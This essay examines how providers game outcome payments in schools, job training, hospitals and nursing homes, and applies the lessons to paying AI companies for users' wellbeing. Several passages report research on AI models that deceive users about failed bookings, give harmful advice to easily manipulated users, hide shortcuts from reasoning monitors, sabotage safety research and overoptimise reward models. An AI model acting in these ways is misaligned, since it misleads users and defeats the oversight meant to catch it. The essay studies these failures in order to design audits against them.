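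For wellbeing, the payer could survey everyone and reserve long interviews for cases where the survey leaves the most doubt about what the provider did. But the experiment made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The customer knew in advance how often each model would write a long answer and how often it would pass the check, and the provider could only choose between models. A real provider could use the cheap model and pad its answers. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

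### Whether an AI company would respond more strongly

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly AI companies respond to outcome payments. *Teaming Up with AI* assumes that providers weigh payment against cost much as other firms do, and gives an example of how quickly they can act on that trade-off. Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found that it had become worse at complex tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to changes that let the model set its own thinking time and made medium effort the default.

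A strong response to payment is a reason to pay a higher rate when the measure is sound, because each dollar at risk buys more improvement. But if the measure is distorted, a stronger response mainly increases both the gain from a well-chosen rate and the loss from one set too high. Suppose the company in the worked example could make every change at a tenth of the cost, and so made changes ten times as large. The best rate would still be 0.4, but the net value at that rate would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the loss at a rate of 1 would grow from 0.125 to 1.25.

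The best bonus rate also depends on which changes are easiest for the provider to make. Teachers and doctors can mislead the people they serve too, but professional pride probably makes many of them reluctant to. For an AI company, flattery may be the easiest change of all, and OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in 2025 without meaning to. In the worked example, if a step towards flattery costs the company half as much as an equal step towards real help, the best bonus rate is zero. If it costs less than half, any bonus leaves users worse off.

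Before signing, a payer could ask the company to train one version of its assistant purely to raise the survey score and try it on a small group of volunteers who know about the experiment. If the survey score rises but the audit measure doesn't, the payer should fix the survey before tying any payment to it.

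## Collecting the data and detecting manipulation

A provider that can change the data can earn an outcome payment without improving anything. Some providers have falsified answers. Others have chosen a date or recorded a diagnosis that favored them, often without breaking a rule. Investigators have usually caught them by comparing the rewarded measure with information that nobody had a reason to alter.

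### Changed answers in Chicago and Atlanta

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and school staff in Chicago. They had every answer that pupils in third to seventh grade gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, and searched for classes that showed two warning signs at once.

The first sign was a jump in scores that didn't last. If a teacher corrects pupils' answers, the class gains a lot this year but little the next, because nobody has learned anything. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by their gains, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and calculated

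score signal = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

A class in the middle both years gets 0.5. One that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year gets 1.71.

The second sign was a strange pattern of answers, which they judged in four ways:

1. They found the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to have arisen by chance.
2. They measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test.
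3. They checked whether the matching was concentrated in a few questions.
4. They checked whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with pupils elsewhere who had the same total score.

Either sign can have an innocent cause, so Jacob and Levitt estimated cheating from how often the two occurred together. The signs were only weakly related in classes with unremarkable answers, but short-lived jumps in scores suddenly became much more common in classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how common the jumps would have been there if the weak relationship had continued, and attributed the excess to cheating. They concluded that staff cheated in at least 4–5% of classes each year.

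The true figure is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets, changing three answers for a quarter of a class, their method caught the change only 4% of the time. It caught slightly under 60% of cases in which they changed six answers for half the class. But it flagged a simulated class with equally large gains from good teaching only 2% of the time.

In spring 2002 the school district let the researchers check the method. A few weeks after the ordinary test, more than 100 classes took a second test under conditions that prevented cheating.

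| Classes | Reading gain over the year | Change on reading retest | Maths gain over the year | Change on maths retest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strange answers, large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Strange answers, ordinary gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Normal answers, large gains | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random classes, both subjects combined | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

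The suspected cheats lost most of their unusual gains, and the good teachers kept theirs. The district used the results to discipline some staff.

Some teachers in California could earn up to $25,000 for large gains, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* Chicago's teachers had far less money at stake. From 1996 Chicago threatened to reorganise schools with very low reading scores, though it didn't reorganise any elementary school during the study, and it began holding back pupils who failed. Cheating still rose in weak classes. In a class one standard deviation below average, the threat to schools raised the chance of cheating on any one test by 0.43 percentage points, and the policy of holding back pupils raised it by 0.65, against an average chance of 1.1%.

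In Atlanta, journalists at the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported improbable gains in test scores, and the state then counted the answers that someone had changed from wrong to right. In 2011, state investigators reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed, and a jury later convicted 11 people of racketeering. Tim Sass and colleagues (2015) estimated that pupils whose answers staff had changed fell roughly a quarter to half a year behind in reading afterwards. A likely reason is that their false scores hid their need for extra help.

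### Convenient dates and extra diagnoses

American job training centres that earned rewards for trainees with jobs could wait up to 90 days after training ended to report each result, so they could raise their results without falsifying anything. In a chapter of Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke describe how centres tended to report trainees with jobs straight away and wait for the others to find work. This raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

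Centres also moved failures from one year to another. Suppose the target is 60%, and a centre has reported 100 trainees, of whom 63 have jobs. Ten more are unemployed and still inside the 90-day window. The centre can report five of them and finish the year at 63 ÷ 105, or exactly 60%, so it saves the other five for next year. If only 50 of the 100 had jobs, it would miss the target anyway, so it would report all ten now to keep them out of next year's results.

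This distorted the statistics and also affected the training itself. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of their year, and people who trained in June had smaller gains in later earnings. Centres that manipulated dates more also raised trainees' earnings less, which suggests that the manipulation took staff time away from training.

In the early 1990s the Department of Labor began measuring employment three months after training. There is some evidence that centres responded with "quick fixes", such as transport allowances that helped people stay in work until the measurement date. Courty describes the programme's history as a loop in which managers learned to game a measure, the government found out and changed it, and managers could then look for ways to game the new one.

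Maine paid addiction clinics partly by results, and the clinics themselves reported how their clients were doing. In *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, Lu (1999) developed a way to split the reported improvement into a true effect and a systematic reporting error. Lu found evidence of such errors, which held up in most checks. In *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment*, Lu and Ma (2006) used a more direct approach, comparing two records of the same treatment for about 700 cases in Maine.

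Hospitals can look better by recording more diagnoses. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. If a hospital records more illnesses for the same patients, Medicare expects more of them to return, and the hospital's adjusted rate falls. Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) attributed 63% of the apparent fall in readmissions for the targeted conditions to hospitals recording more illnesses.

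Much of the apparent fall may have had an innocent cause. In 2011 Medicare's electronic claims began to accept up to 25 diagnoses instead of about ten, and Ody and colleagues (2019) estimated that this change explained nearly half of the fall. A payer should therefore check whether a form has changed before it accuses anyone of fraud or pays for the improvement.

Nursing homes have had more control over their data. CMS bases their star ratings partly on inspections and partly on data the homes report. In 2014 the *New York Times* looked at homes on a federal watch list for poor care and found that nearly two-thirds had four or five stars on the self-reported measures. Sanghavi and colleagues (2020) used hospital claims to identify serious falls by residents and found that the homes had reported only 57.5% of them.

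The ratings also depend on how many residents receive antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to sedate people with dementia. The count excludes residents with schizophrenia, because the drugs are a normal treatment for it, so a false diagnosis improves a home's rating. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the share of residents with a schizophrenia diagnosis had risen by 70% since 2012, to one in nine, compared with about one in 150 people in the general population. Federal inspectors found that Medicare had no record of schizophrenia treatment for nearly a third of these residents.

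### When the provider talks to the respondent every day

Each of these providers had to alter, delay or omit a record. An AI company may not need to, because its assistant can influence what a user believes about her own life before she takes the survey. Her answers would then be sincere, and an auditor checking the records would find nothing wrong.

An assistant can learn to do this even if nobody at the company intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small AI models to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to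 give it.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice, while behaving well with almost everyone else. In a contract with 100,000 users, that would mean 2,000 people getting harmful advice while the average score looked fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected little or nothing. The experiment used old models and no real people, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, but it does show that a company can't rule out this behaviour by testing its assistant on typical users.

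AI models can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran nearly 19,000 conversations. On a 100-point scale, AI models shifted people's views on British policy 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to an AI model raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence.

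The AI models did better mainly because they made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People may also resist less when they know they are talking to an AI model. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI model wrote every reply, but researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it.

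Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

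An effect of 0.034 is reassuring for elections, but it is a problem for a wellbeing contract, because the real benefit may be as small as the 0.043 effect of the average American teacher bonus. If covert persuasion shifted wellbeing answers as much as it shifted political ones, a payer could mistake the shift for a modest improvement in wellbeing.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant can do this. People know their own lives better than they know economic policy, which should make them harder to persuade, but their lives also come up in conversation far more often. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects in experiments haven't appeared in the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects persuasion to be harder there. One obstacle for a political campaign is getting people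 to talk to its chatbot. A wellbeing assistant's users already talk to it, and it could openly invite a user to look back on her progress the evening before a survey.

A payer can't forbid the assistant to influence how users see their lives, because good therapy does that too. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction is useful but hard to apply to thousands of conversations. A payer could more easily enforce a narrower rule that bars the assistant from bringing up the survey, suggesting an answer or having access to the survey date.

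Delaying the survey also helps. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who talk to an assistant every day never have such a gap, so the payer could ask a random sample of users to pause for a few weeks before answering. Some of the assistant's real benefits may also fade during the pause, so the result would be a cautious estimate.

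### Punishing only what an auditor can see

If an auditor finds an assistant coaching users, penalising it whenever its words look like coaching could teach it to hide the coaching. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar problem at Google. During training, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning that the model wrote down before acting. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In an earlier experiment on coding tasks, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

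Williams and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking example, this made the model stop lying about failed bookings and start talking users out of the trip, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour.

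A payer should keep some of its tests secret and forbid the company to train on them. It should also base penalties on a gap between the results that determine payment and independent results, as well as on suspicious phrases in the assistant's replies. An assistant can learn to avoid a phrase, but to close the gap it would have to influence answers to questions the company hasn't seen.

### Safeguards compared

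| Safeguard | Cost | Evidence that it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent survey | A few dollars per answer | Strong | Beliefs the assistant has already changed |
| Random audit | High per case, but few cases needed | Strong | Influence too subtle for a reader to notice |
| Unannounced timing | Almost nothing | Moderate | Constant coaching |
| Cross-check with unpaid data | Low where records exist | Strong for finding false reports | Feelings that leave no record |
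| Penalties | Low until someone disputes them | Depends on the chance of detection | Anything that nobody can prove |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | A share of the money recovered | Moderate | Manipulation that no employee knows about |

An independent survey works only if the surveyor doesn't depend on the company. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a trial that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and randomly checked their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those factories polluted less. Similarly, teachers in Chicago who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat.

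For an AI contract, the payer should hire the surveyor and contact users outside the app. If each answer costs $10, surveying 6,300 users costs $63,000. That is about 0.26% of the $24 million a year that 100,000 people pay for $20-a-month subscriptions.

Random audits can deter cheating as well as detect it. Olken (2007) found that raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending on Indonesian village roads by about 8 percentage points. Auditing an AI assistant would require reading private conversations, so the payer should ask users for consent and sample randomly from those who agree. The company shouldn't know which users agreed. Those users may also differ from the rest.

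A company can't prepare for a survey if it doesn't know the date. Inspectors visit American nursing homes without warning, but roughly once a year, so the homes can guess when they will come. Geng and colleagues (2019) found from payroll records that staffing rose before and during inspections and fell afterwards. A payer can survey each user on a random day, then compare the conversations just before that day with those from other weeks. If the assistant talks more about progress just before surveys, the date has probably leaked.

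Cross-checks exposed the unreported falls and the doubtful schizophrenia diagnoses. Wellbeing shows up in fewer records, but a payer could compare survey answers with sick days or prescriptions if users agree to share them. These records can show when a large reported improvement across thousands of people isn't reflected in other data, though they can't establish whether one person feels better.

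A fine deters cheating only if it is larger than the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. At the 4% detection rate for mild cheating in Chicago, the fine would have to exceed 25 times the gain. A fine that large requires better proof than a statistical warning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes cheat, and a method catches half of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 25 cheating classes and 19 honest ones. It is much fairer to do as Chicago did, using an inexpensive first check to decide whom to retest and punishing people only after the retest.

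Lighter penalties for providers that admit errors can also help, because they save the payer an investigation. When CMS began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes in 2023, it said it would lower the star ratings of homes with serious errors but would consider a smaller penalty for those that admitted their errors before the audit began.

Employees often know about cheating long before an auditor does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds in the study's health care sample and 14% of those in other industries. American law often gives whistleblowers in health care a share of the money recovered. In Atlanta, by contrast, investigators found that school managers had retaliated against people who reported cheating. An AI contract should protect and reward engineers who report that their company trained its assistant to raise survey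 answers. They won't be able to report manipulation that the model learned by itself, so the payer still needs the independent survey.

Before each survey, the payer could also warn users that the company earns more when they report feeling better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 policy issues studied, by an estimated 2 points or more. But some users may like their assistant enough to give it a higher score as a favour, so the payer should first test the warning on a random half of users to see whether it raises or lowers their scores.

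## Keeping the measure meaningful over time

A measure can work well when a contract begins and mislead the payer a few years later, even if nobody has cheated. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in the 1970s, when central banks began using measures of the money supply to guide policy. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a reliable pattern in the data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". In an account reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalls this as a throwaway joke, based on his observation that such patterns had broken down most badly for the measures policymakers had chosen as targets. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that a pattern can be real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

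The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, objects to using this quote as a case against testing. In its reading, Campbell believed that measurement was essential and that evaluators could limit the distortion.

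### How honest work inflates a score

Teachers can inflate test scores without breaking any rules. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, describes two ways. In reallocation, teachers spend more time on the parts of a subject that the test covers and less on the rest. Pupils get better at the tested parts, but their scores overstate how well they know the whole subject. In coaching, teachers prepare pupils for incidental features of the test, such as its usual wording or layout.

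New York's seventh-grade mathematics test shows how easy coaching can be. Over four years, five questions asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, and four of those questions asked for the largest of four numbers. A pupil who didn't know what an exponent is could get these right by picking the number with the biggest exponent and, if two tied, the one with the bigger number in front.

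A better-designed test can still produce inflated scores. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that this happens even when the test matches the curriculum, if teachers neglect other material that matters. He added that coaching requires a predictable test, and that tests usually are predictable.

An AI company with good intentions could still focus on what a survey measures and give users practice at answering it. The PHQ-9 asks about sleep, appetite and concentration but not about friendship. If an assistant focuses on sleep, its users may sleep better and score better while staying just as lonely. If it also asks them every evening how often they felt down, they may settle into a habitual answer and repeat it in the survey.

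### Measuring inflation

To estimate inflation, the payer compares the rewarded measure with an audit measure of the same goal. The two may use different scales, so it first divides each gain by that measure's standard deviation:

inflation = gain on the rewarded measure − gain on the audit measure

Suppose a provider is paid according to users' life satisfaction, which rises by 0.3 points more than the comparison group's. If the standard deviation is 2 points, that is a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. If a measure that doesn't affect payment improves by only 0.05 standard deviations, the estimated inflation is 0.10 standard deviations, and two-thirds of the apparent benefit is in doubt.

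In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding and sanctioning schools based on a new state test. The legislature wanted the test to reflect the same content as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national sample test, which made NAEP an unusually good check on the state results. According to Daniel Koretz, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test in two years but did not rise on NAEP. Education Week (2008) reports that the NAEP scores fell slightly. In mathematics, RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Koretz and Sheila Barron, found that the gain on the state test after three years was about four times the gain on NAEP.

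In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' first score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Scores on Texas's state test rose so much in the 1990s that people called the gains the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared them with the state's gains on NAEP, a national test. Fourth-grade reading rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. By 1998 the gap between white and black pupils was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP, where it had widened slightly. A payer that relied on the state test would have rewarded Texas for narrowing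 a gap that was probably growing.

Klein and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, though they thought narrow test preparation was a plausible one. Another team at RAND, the research organisation where they worked, had praised Texas's NAEP results. The two teams had asked different questions, though their findings seemed to contradict each other, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes. Texas pupils could do well on NAEP for their backgrounds while the state test exaggerated how fast they were improving. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved faster than the country on NAEP, but by much less than its own test suggested.

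The third case is a randomised trial, so the effect of the reward is easier to see. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 Kenyan primary schools. For two years, teachers in half of the schools could win prizes, such as suits and tea sets, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the government exams that determined the prizes. On a separate exam with a different format, the difference was close to zero.

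| Case | Gain on the rewarded test | Gain on the audit test | Estimated inflation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | about 0.75 | 0 | about 0.75 |
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, white pupils, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Kenya, second year, compared with other schools | 0.136 | −0.017 | 0.153 |

The Kenyan estimate is the least certain. If the errors in the two exam results are independent, its margin of error is about ±0.19, so there may have been no inflation. But the teachers' behaviour fits the low gain on the second exam, since they held more exam preparation sessions but didn't come to school more often or set more homework.

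Scores on the prize formula rose even more than the exam scores, by 0.22 standard deviations. About two-thirds of that gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam, though the dropout rate didn't fall. The formula gave absent pupils very low marks so that schools wouldn't push weak pupils out, which meant a school could raise its average by getting a pupil to turn up, whether or not she had learned anything. A wellbeing contract that counts missing answers as failures would likewise let a provider raise its score by getting more users to answer. Reminding users to answer is harmless, but the payer should send the reminders itself, to both users and the comparison group, so that it doesn't pay for extra answers as if they were improvements in wellbeing.

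Richard Phelps disputes the usual explanation that coaching inflates test scores. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, he points instead to lax security and cheating by school staff, and objects that a central piece of evidence for coaching comes from an unnamed district and unnamed tests. Cheating does explain some inflated scores, as happened in Chicago, but it doesn't easily explain why Kentucky's teachers credited test preparation for score gains.

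Inflation is usually much smaller than it was in Kentucky. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that, across American states since 2009, state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Some of that gap may reflect differences in what the tests cover. Even so, it is slightly larger than the average effect of American teacher bonuses, 0.043 standard deviations, so ordinary drift could account for all of a typical effect.

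Audit measures are noisy too. reardon and colleagues put the reliability of NAEP's two-year trends at 0.49, so about half of the variation between states is error. With 6,300 users and a comparison group of the same size, each measured gain has a margin of error of about ±0.035 standard deviations. If different people answer the two measures, the margin for inflation is 0.035 × √2, or about ±0.05. A payer could barely detect the average American drift with groups that large, and could not detect it with a few hundred people.

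### When the same answer comes to mean something else

Surveys drift in ways that exams don't. For example, people tend to report more distress the first time they answer a questionnaire than later. Shrout and colleagues (2018), in *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports*, had people join surveys at different times. On the same dates, first-time respondents reported more negative moods and symptoms than people who had answered before. A company paid for the change from a user's first answer would profit from this drop in reported distress. The payer can correct for it by surveying the comparison group on the same schedule.

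People also change what they compare their lives with. A woman who used to see nobody may call one weekly visit a good social life, then find it too little once she has made friends. Her wellbeing score could stay at 6 while her life improves. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) call this "response shift", a term that also covers changes in what people value and in what they mean by quality of life.

Changes in how people interpret a wellbeing scale may have a large effect on their answers over long periods. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2025) used people's ratings of their past lives to estimate how they had reinterpreted the scale. With this correction, Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, although their uncorrected answers hardly changed. The correction depends on people remembering their past lives accurately, which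 they may not.

An AI assistant could raise or lower the standards by which users judge their lives. Encouraging ambition may make users harder to satisfy even as their lives improve, while having them list three good things every evening may make them content with less. Some people would call that contentment a real gain in wellbeing and others would call it resignation, so the payer has to decide in advance whether to pay for it. A comparison group can't settle this because the assistant changes only its users' standards.

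A simpler problem is that rating scales and tests have a ceiling. Someone who rates her life at 9 out of 10 can add only one point, so a successful company will show smaller gains as its users approach the top. A ceiling can also hide score inflation. Klein and colleagues noted that some Texas pupils were already near the maximum on the state test, and that without this limit the state test's gains would have exceeded those on NAEP by even more.

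### Training an assistant on the score

AI developers have studied a fast version of this problem since at least 2022. They often train an assistant to earn high scores from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Those scores only approximate what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. They let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised assistants to please the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. When the system generated many replies and picked the one with the highest score, the true gain followed a simple curve:

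true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the assistant's replies have moved from where they started, α is how much the first changes help, and β is how quickly the imitation becomes misleading. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the true gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Larger reward models with more data allowed more training before the true gain declined. The models were small by today's standards, and the "true preferences" also came from a model.

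*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later tested whether developers can fix this by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh simulated feedback. Over-optimisation usually declined from round to round, but the improvements also got smaller. Restarting each round from the original assistant was the safest approach. Assistants that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. So when a payer replaces a survey that no longer tracks wellbeing, it may also need the company to undo what the assistant learned from the old one.

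MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety research. A measure can also improve while the behaviour it is meant to track gets worse, as happened when Google accidentally penalised shortcuts.

None of these experiments measured wellbeing, but together with the school results they suggest that wellbeing scores could drift as far in months as school test scores do in years. A school gets one set of test results a year, while an AI company can try several versions of its assistant in a week and keep the one that scores best. If each monthly update added 0.01 standard deviations of inflation, the total after a year would be 0.12, compared with 0.05 over two years in American schools. Nobody seems to have tested this inference.

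Slow surveys would offer some protection, because a company can't learn much from one answer a year. But it could train a model to predict users' survey answers from their conversations, and then train the assistant to raise the prediction. That would recreate the setup Gao and colleagues studied. The payer could ask the company to disclose any such model and compare the model's predictions with independent survey answers after each major update.

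### Keeping the measure fresh

Checks made before a contract starts provide little evidence that a measure will stay meaningful later. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, credit Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that evidence from low-stakes tests can't justify using the same tests for accountability. The reliability studies of the PHQ-9 have the same limitation, because nobody was paying the patients' clinics for lower scores.

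The payer also has to compare the gains on the rewarded and audit measures, because checking that the two still correlate isn't enough. In Kentucky, the correlation between the two tests stayed stable during severe score inflation, since scores can rise across the board while the strongest pupils stay on top.

Rotating the questions makes coaching harder. Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed hiding unfamiliar questions in an ordinary test and treating a gap between scores on the familiar and unfamiliar ones as a warning that coaching has inflated the results. Early pilots detected some inflation. But the new questions have to differ enough that coaching on the old ones doesn't help, and still measure the same thing. Designers may also need two or three rounds of a test to see which of its recurring features teachers can exploit. Koretz also expects scores to become less stable from year to year.

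A payer that rotates questions also has to put the old and new ones on one scale. Test designers usually do this by repeating a few questions every year. If coaching has made those questions easier, the inflation carries over to the new scale. Koretz would like to link tests using pupils who have never taken the high-stakes test, but doubts that enough schools would take part. A wellbeing payer with a holdout group already has such people, and can set the new scale by asking them both sets of questions.

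An audit measure must stay unimportant to the company, which is difficult once anyone publishes the results. The first study to identify score inflation took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure but faced no formal rewards or sanctions. Four years after the district changed tests, third-grade mathematics scores were inflated by half a school year. An AI company might likewise train its model to raise an audit score that newspapers report, even if no payment depends on it. The payer could keep a large bank of questions, use a different selection each time and publish only the overall result.

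Replacing the whole measure on a fixed schedule avoids arguments about whether it still works. Kentucky's scores had diverged from NAEP scores within two years, so a five-year schedule would have been too slow there. For an assistant that changes every month, an annual review seems sensible, with the old and new measures running side by side for a few months.

Researchers sometimes correct for changing standards by asking people to rate short descriptions of fictional lives as well as their own. King and colleagues (2004) used this method to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, but they also rated the same fictional people much higher than the Mexican respondents did. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two countries. If an assistant's users begin to rate an unchanged description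 of a lonely man more favourably, their standards have probably fallen. The method assumes that people judge others by the same standards as themselves, and it makes the survey longer.

### What happens when the payments stop

In Kenya, in the year after the prizes ended, the prize schools' advantage on the formula fell from 0.22 standard deviations to 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero.

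In 2014, the NHS stopped paying family doctors in England for some indicators and kept paying for others. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin et al., 2018) tracked 12 retired indicators and six that remained, using records from 2,819 practices. Performance on all 12 retired indicators fell in the first year, while performance on the other six hardly changed.

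The size of the fall depended on how the information got into the records. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62 percentage points, while thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12. Laboratory results update the record automatically, but a doctor has to enter advice by hand. Many doctors may have kept giving advice without recording it, or may previously have ticked the box after a very brief conversation.

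Scotland abolished its version of the scheme in 2016, while England kept most of it. Morales and colleagues (2023), in a controlled study in the *BMJ*, compared the two countries on 16 indicators. After three years, ten were significantly worse in Scotland than expected from the comparison with England. Recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness had fallen by 40 percentage points, and foot screening for diabetes by 23. Flu vaccination did not differ significantly.

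Blood pressure control also fell, by 13 to 19 points depending on the patients' condition. This is more worrying than missing tick boxes, but some of the fall may reflect fewer measurements rather than more high blood pressure, because a patient without a recent reading doesn't count as controlled. Fewer measurements could still harm patients whose doctors then miss a problem.

The falls in blood pressure control were much larger than the gains researchers had attributed to introducing the payments. That could mean the payments had sustained more good care than the early studies detected, or that doctors had come to treat unpaid work as optional. These explanations lead to opposite advice about whether to introduce payments at all, and the Scottish results can't show which is right.

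An AI payer could learn more by first ending the payment for a random half of users, while the surveyor keeps asking everyone the same questions. The company would have to know which users no longer earned it money, so the payer could also see whether the company neglected them. If only the rewarded score fell in that half, the payment had probably been improving survey answers rather than wellbeing. If the audit measure fell too, the payment had been doing some good, and the payer would have a reason to restore it.

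## Which contract designs have lasted

England has paid its family doctors for quality scores for more than 20 years, although nobody has shown that the payments save lives. Lasting a long time is therefore not enough reason to copy a design. An independent evaluation should also have found gains relative to a comparison group, on a measure that someone audits or that isn't tied to payment. Five years is a reasonable minimum for how long a design should have lasted, since many schemes look good for two.

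### A budget for each patient in Massachusetts

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a private health insurer, introduced its Alternative Quality Contract in 2009. The contract gives a group of doctors a yearly spending target for all of its patients' care, adjusted for how ill the patients are. The group keeps part of any savings and pays part of any spending above the target. This rewards doctors for withholding care, so the insurer also scores them on 64 quality measures. The score sets a bonus and changes the group's share of any savings or losses.

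*Health care spending, utilization, and quality 8 years into global payment* (Song, 2019) compared patients of the first groups to join with privately insured people in eight other north-eastern states. Over eight years, average annual spending on claims rose by $461 less per patient in Massachusetts, a saving of 11.7%. At first, doctors saved money mainly by referring patients to cheaper providers. Later, they ordered fewer laboratory tests and scans, and their patients made fewer emergency visits. Recorded illness didn't rise relative to the other states, so upcoding doesn't explain the savings.

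The insurer lost money at first. For the groups that joined in 2009 and 2010, incentive payments were 16–17% of claims up to 2012, while adjusted savings were 9%. From 2013 to 2016, savings were about 14% and payments 13–14%, so on these figures the insurer roughly broke even. The comparison leaves out any bonuses that insurers paid in the other states, and counting them would make Massachusetts look better. A payer that reviewed the contract after three years might well have cancelled it.

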